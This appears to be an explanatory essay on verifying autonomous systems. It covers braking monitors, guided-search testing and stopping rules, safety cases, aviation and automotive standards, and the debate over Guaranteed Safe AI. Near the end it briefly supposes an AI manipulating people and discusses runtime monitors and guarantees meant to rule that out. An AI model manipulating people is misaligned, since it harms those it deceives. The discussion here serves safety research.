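A car approaching a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by at least 4 metres per second squared, needs at most 15.7 metres to stop. A reaction time of half a second adds 5.6 metres, and a position error of up to 1 metre brings the total to 22.3 metres. If the brakes and sensors meet these limits, a monitor that brakes for any pedestrian detected at the crosswalk while the car is at least that far away will stop it in time. The car could still hit a pedestrian if the brakes are weaker, the errors are larger, detection is late, or the pedestrian steps out when the car is already closer.

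Suppose A is breached once in 10,000 crossings and a crash occurs once in 10 million. Measuring the breach rate to within 10 per cent takes about a million crossings, while measuring the crash rate as precisely takes about a billion. Engineers can also count many breaches in records of real driving, without waiting for a crash. The breach rate is only a loose upper bound on the crash rate, a thousand times too high in this example. Guided search can concentrate on runs that breach A, since every remaining failure of the model must be among them.

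### When to stop searching

Testers using random runs can set the number of runs in advance, based on the failure rate they want to rule out. They must not restart the count whenever a run fails. If a system fails once in 1,000 runs, a series of 3,000 has a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. A tester who tries 20 such series has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one with no failures, and reporting only that one would be misleading.

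Random runs can also be used to estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs, a rule that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 10,000 runs reveal six kinds of failure and two of them occurred only once, the estimate is 2 in 10,000. The rule does not apply to guided search, which by design returns to some parts of the space.

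For guided search, stopping is a judgement about cost and about how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Let q be the probability that a failure exists before the search, and d the probability that the search would find it. After an empty search, the probability that a failure exists is

q(1 − d)/(1 − qd)

If q is 50 per cent and d is 90 per cent, an empty search lowers the probability from 50 to 9 per cent. In the ship study, however, the old search found collisions in 19 situations and the retrained one in 55, so the old search found at most 35 per cent of the situations in which a collision was possible. If d is 35 per cent, an empty search lowers the probability only from 50 to 39 per cent.

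Testers rarely know d. They can plant known faults and count how many the search finds, but real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Using several algorithms also helps. In one of the ship situations, two algorithms found no collision and a third found one by taking a wide course followed by a sharp turn. In two other situations, none of the three found a collision, and the researchers concluded from the ships' speeds and routes that interception was infeasible. A proof could confirm this by computing every position each ship can reach and showing that they can never meet. A search that finds nothing can therefore help identify situations where a simple proof might succeed.

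### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in stated conditions. An empty search can support the limited claim that a named method, with a stated budget, found no violation of a stated property in a particular simulator. The safety case should also include the version tested, the starting situations, the disturbance limits and any evidence about d.

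Sitorus and colleagues go further in their background discussion, writing that a system "is deemed safe if no failure is found during a finite exploration". Their own results show that this is a poor rule, because some of their traffic situations would count as safe under one search algorithm and unsafe under another.

Combining different kinds of evidence is also difficult. One approach is to give each component a contract stating what it assumes and what it guarantees. A proof might show that the brakes stop the car if the position error stays below 1 metre, while tests show how often the perception system meets that limit. The contracts must match exactly, so tests of average error cannot be combined with a proof that assumes a maximum error. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists as open problems how to confirm that different techniques are checking the same property and whether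 overall confidence can be quantified.

### What regulators and standards accept

Aviation has the most explicit rules about proof. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both recognise DO-178C, an industry standard for aircraft software, and DO-333, its 2011 supplement on formal methods. Under DO-333, a developer can replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, but must explain why the method is sound and state and justify every assumption. The developer must still run some tests on the real hardware.

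These standards call for tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which is difficult for a trained neural network. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning offers guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, but leaves more autonomous systems for later work.

Rules for automated driving rely more on scenarios and audits. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an automated lane-keeping system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For cases where another vehicle cuts in, the regulation's guidance uses a model of a careful driver who begins to brake 0.75 seconds after perceiving the danger and decelerates at up to 0.774 g. Approval involves auditing the manufacturer's safety evidence and testing the system on a track and on real roads. Manufacturers may also use simulation if they show that it is valid for the scenario. A broader UN regulation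 on automated driving, still in draft at the start of 2026, gives the safety case a central role.

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software. It recommends but does not require formal verification of software units at its two highest safety levels. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a sensor works as designed but cannot detect objects through fog. It calls for developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and guided search is an obvious way to look for the unknown ones.

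None of these texts sets a number of guided runs after which a system counts as safe. Testing a system against a numerical target requires sampling. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95 per cent confidence, from operation alone, that vehicles meet this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night.

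### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose similar guarantees for much more general AI systems. Their framework needs a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. The world model can omit irrelevant detail, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes.

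Andrew Dickson criticised such proposals in 2024, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules for a prover to use, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson also understood most advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach aims for a quantifiable level of risk and does not depend on a zero failure rate.

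That reply answers the objection about zero failures but not the one about modelling. A bound on probability depends on the accuracy of the world model behind it, just as an estimate of P_fail depends on the disturbance model.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach against Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to produce formally verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. One reason he gives is that developers who built only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

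A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which would be necessary to prove that an AI will not manipulate people. This is a strong objection. Engineers can bound a pedestrian's possible positions because there are physical limits on how fast a person can move, but no comparable limit is known for how a person might respond to a persuasive message.

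Any guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, and a runtime monitor can detect when some of those assumptions fail, as in the design proposed for ACAS X. Another comment, that monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee really existed, is therefore less convincing.

GPT-5's proofs with KeYmaera X weaken the objection that proofs take too much expert labour, but not the objection about modelling. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas and notes that guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system. It also suggests extracting algorithms that a neural network has learned and rewriting them as verified code, which it says could work for steering a rocket but probably not for the way a person recognises their mother.
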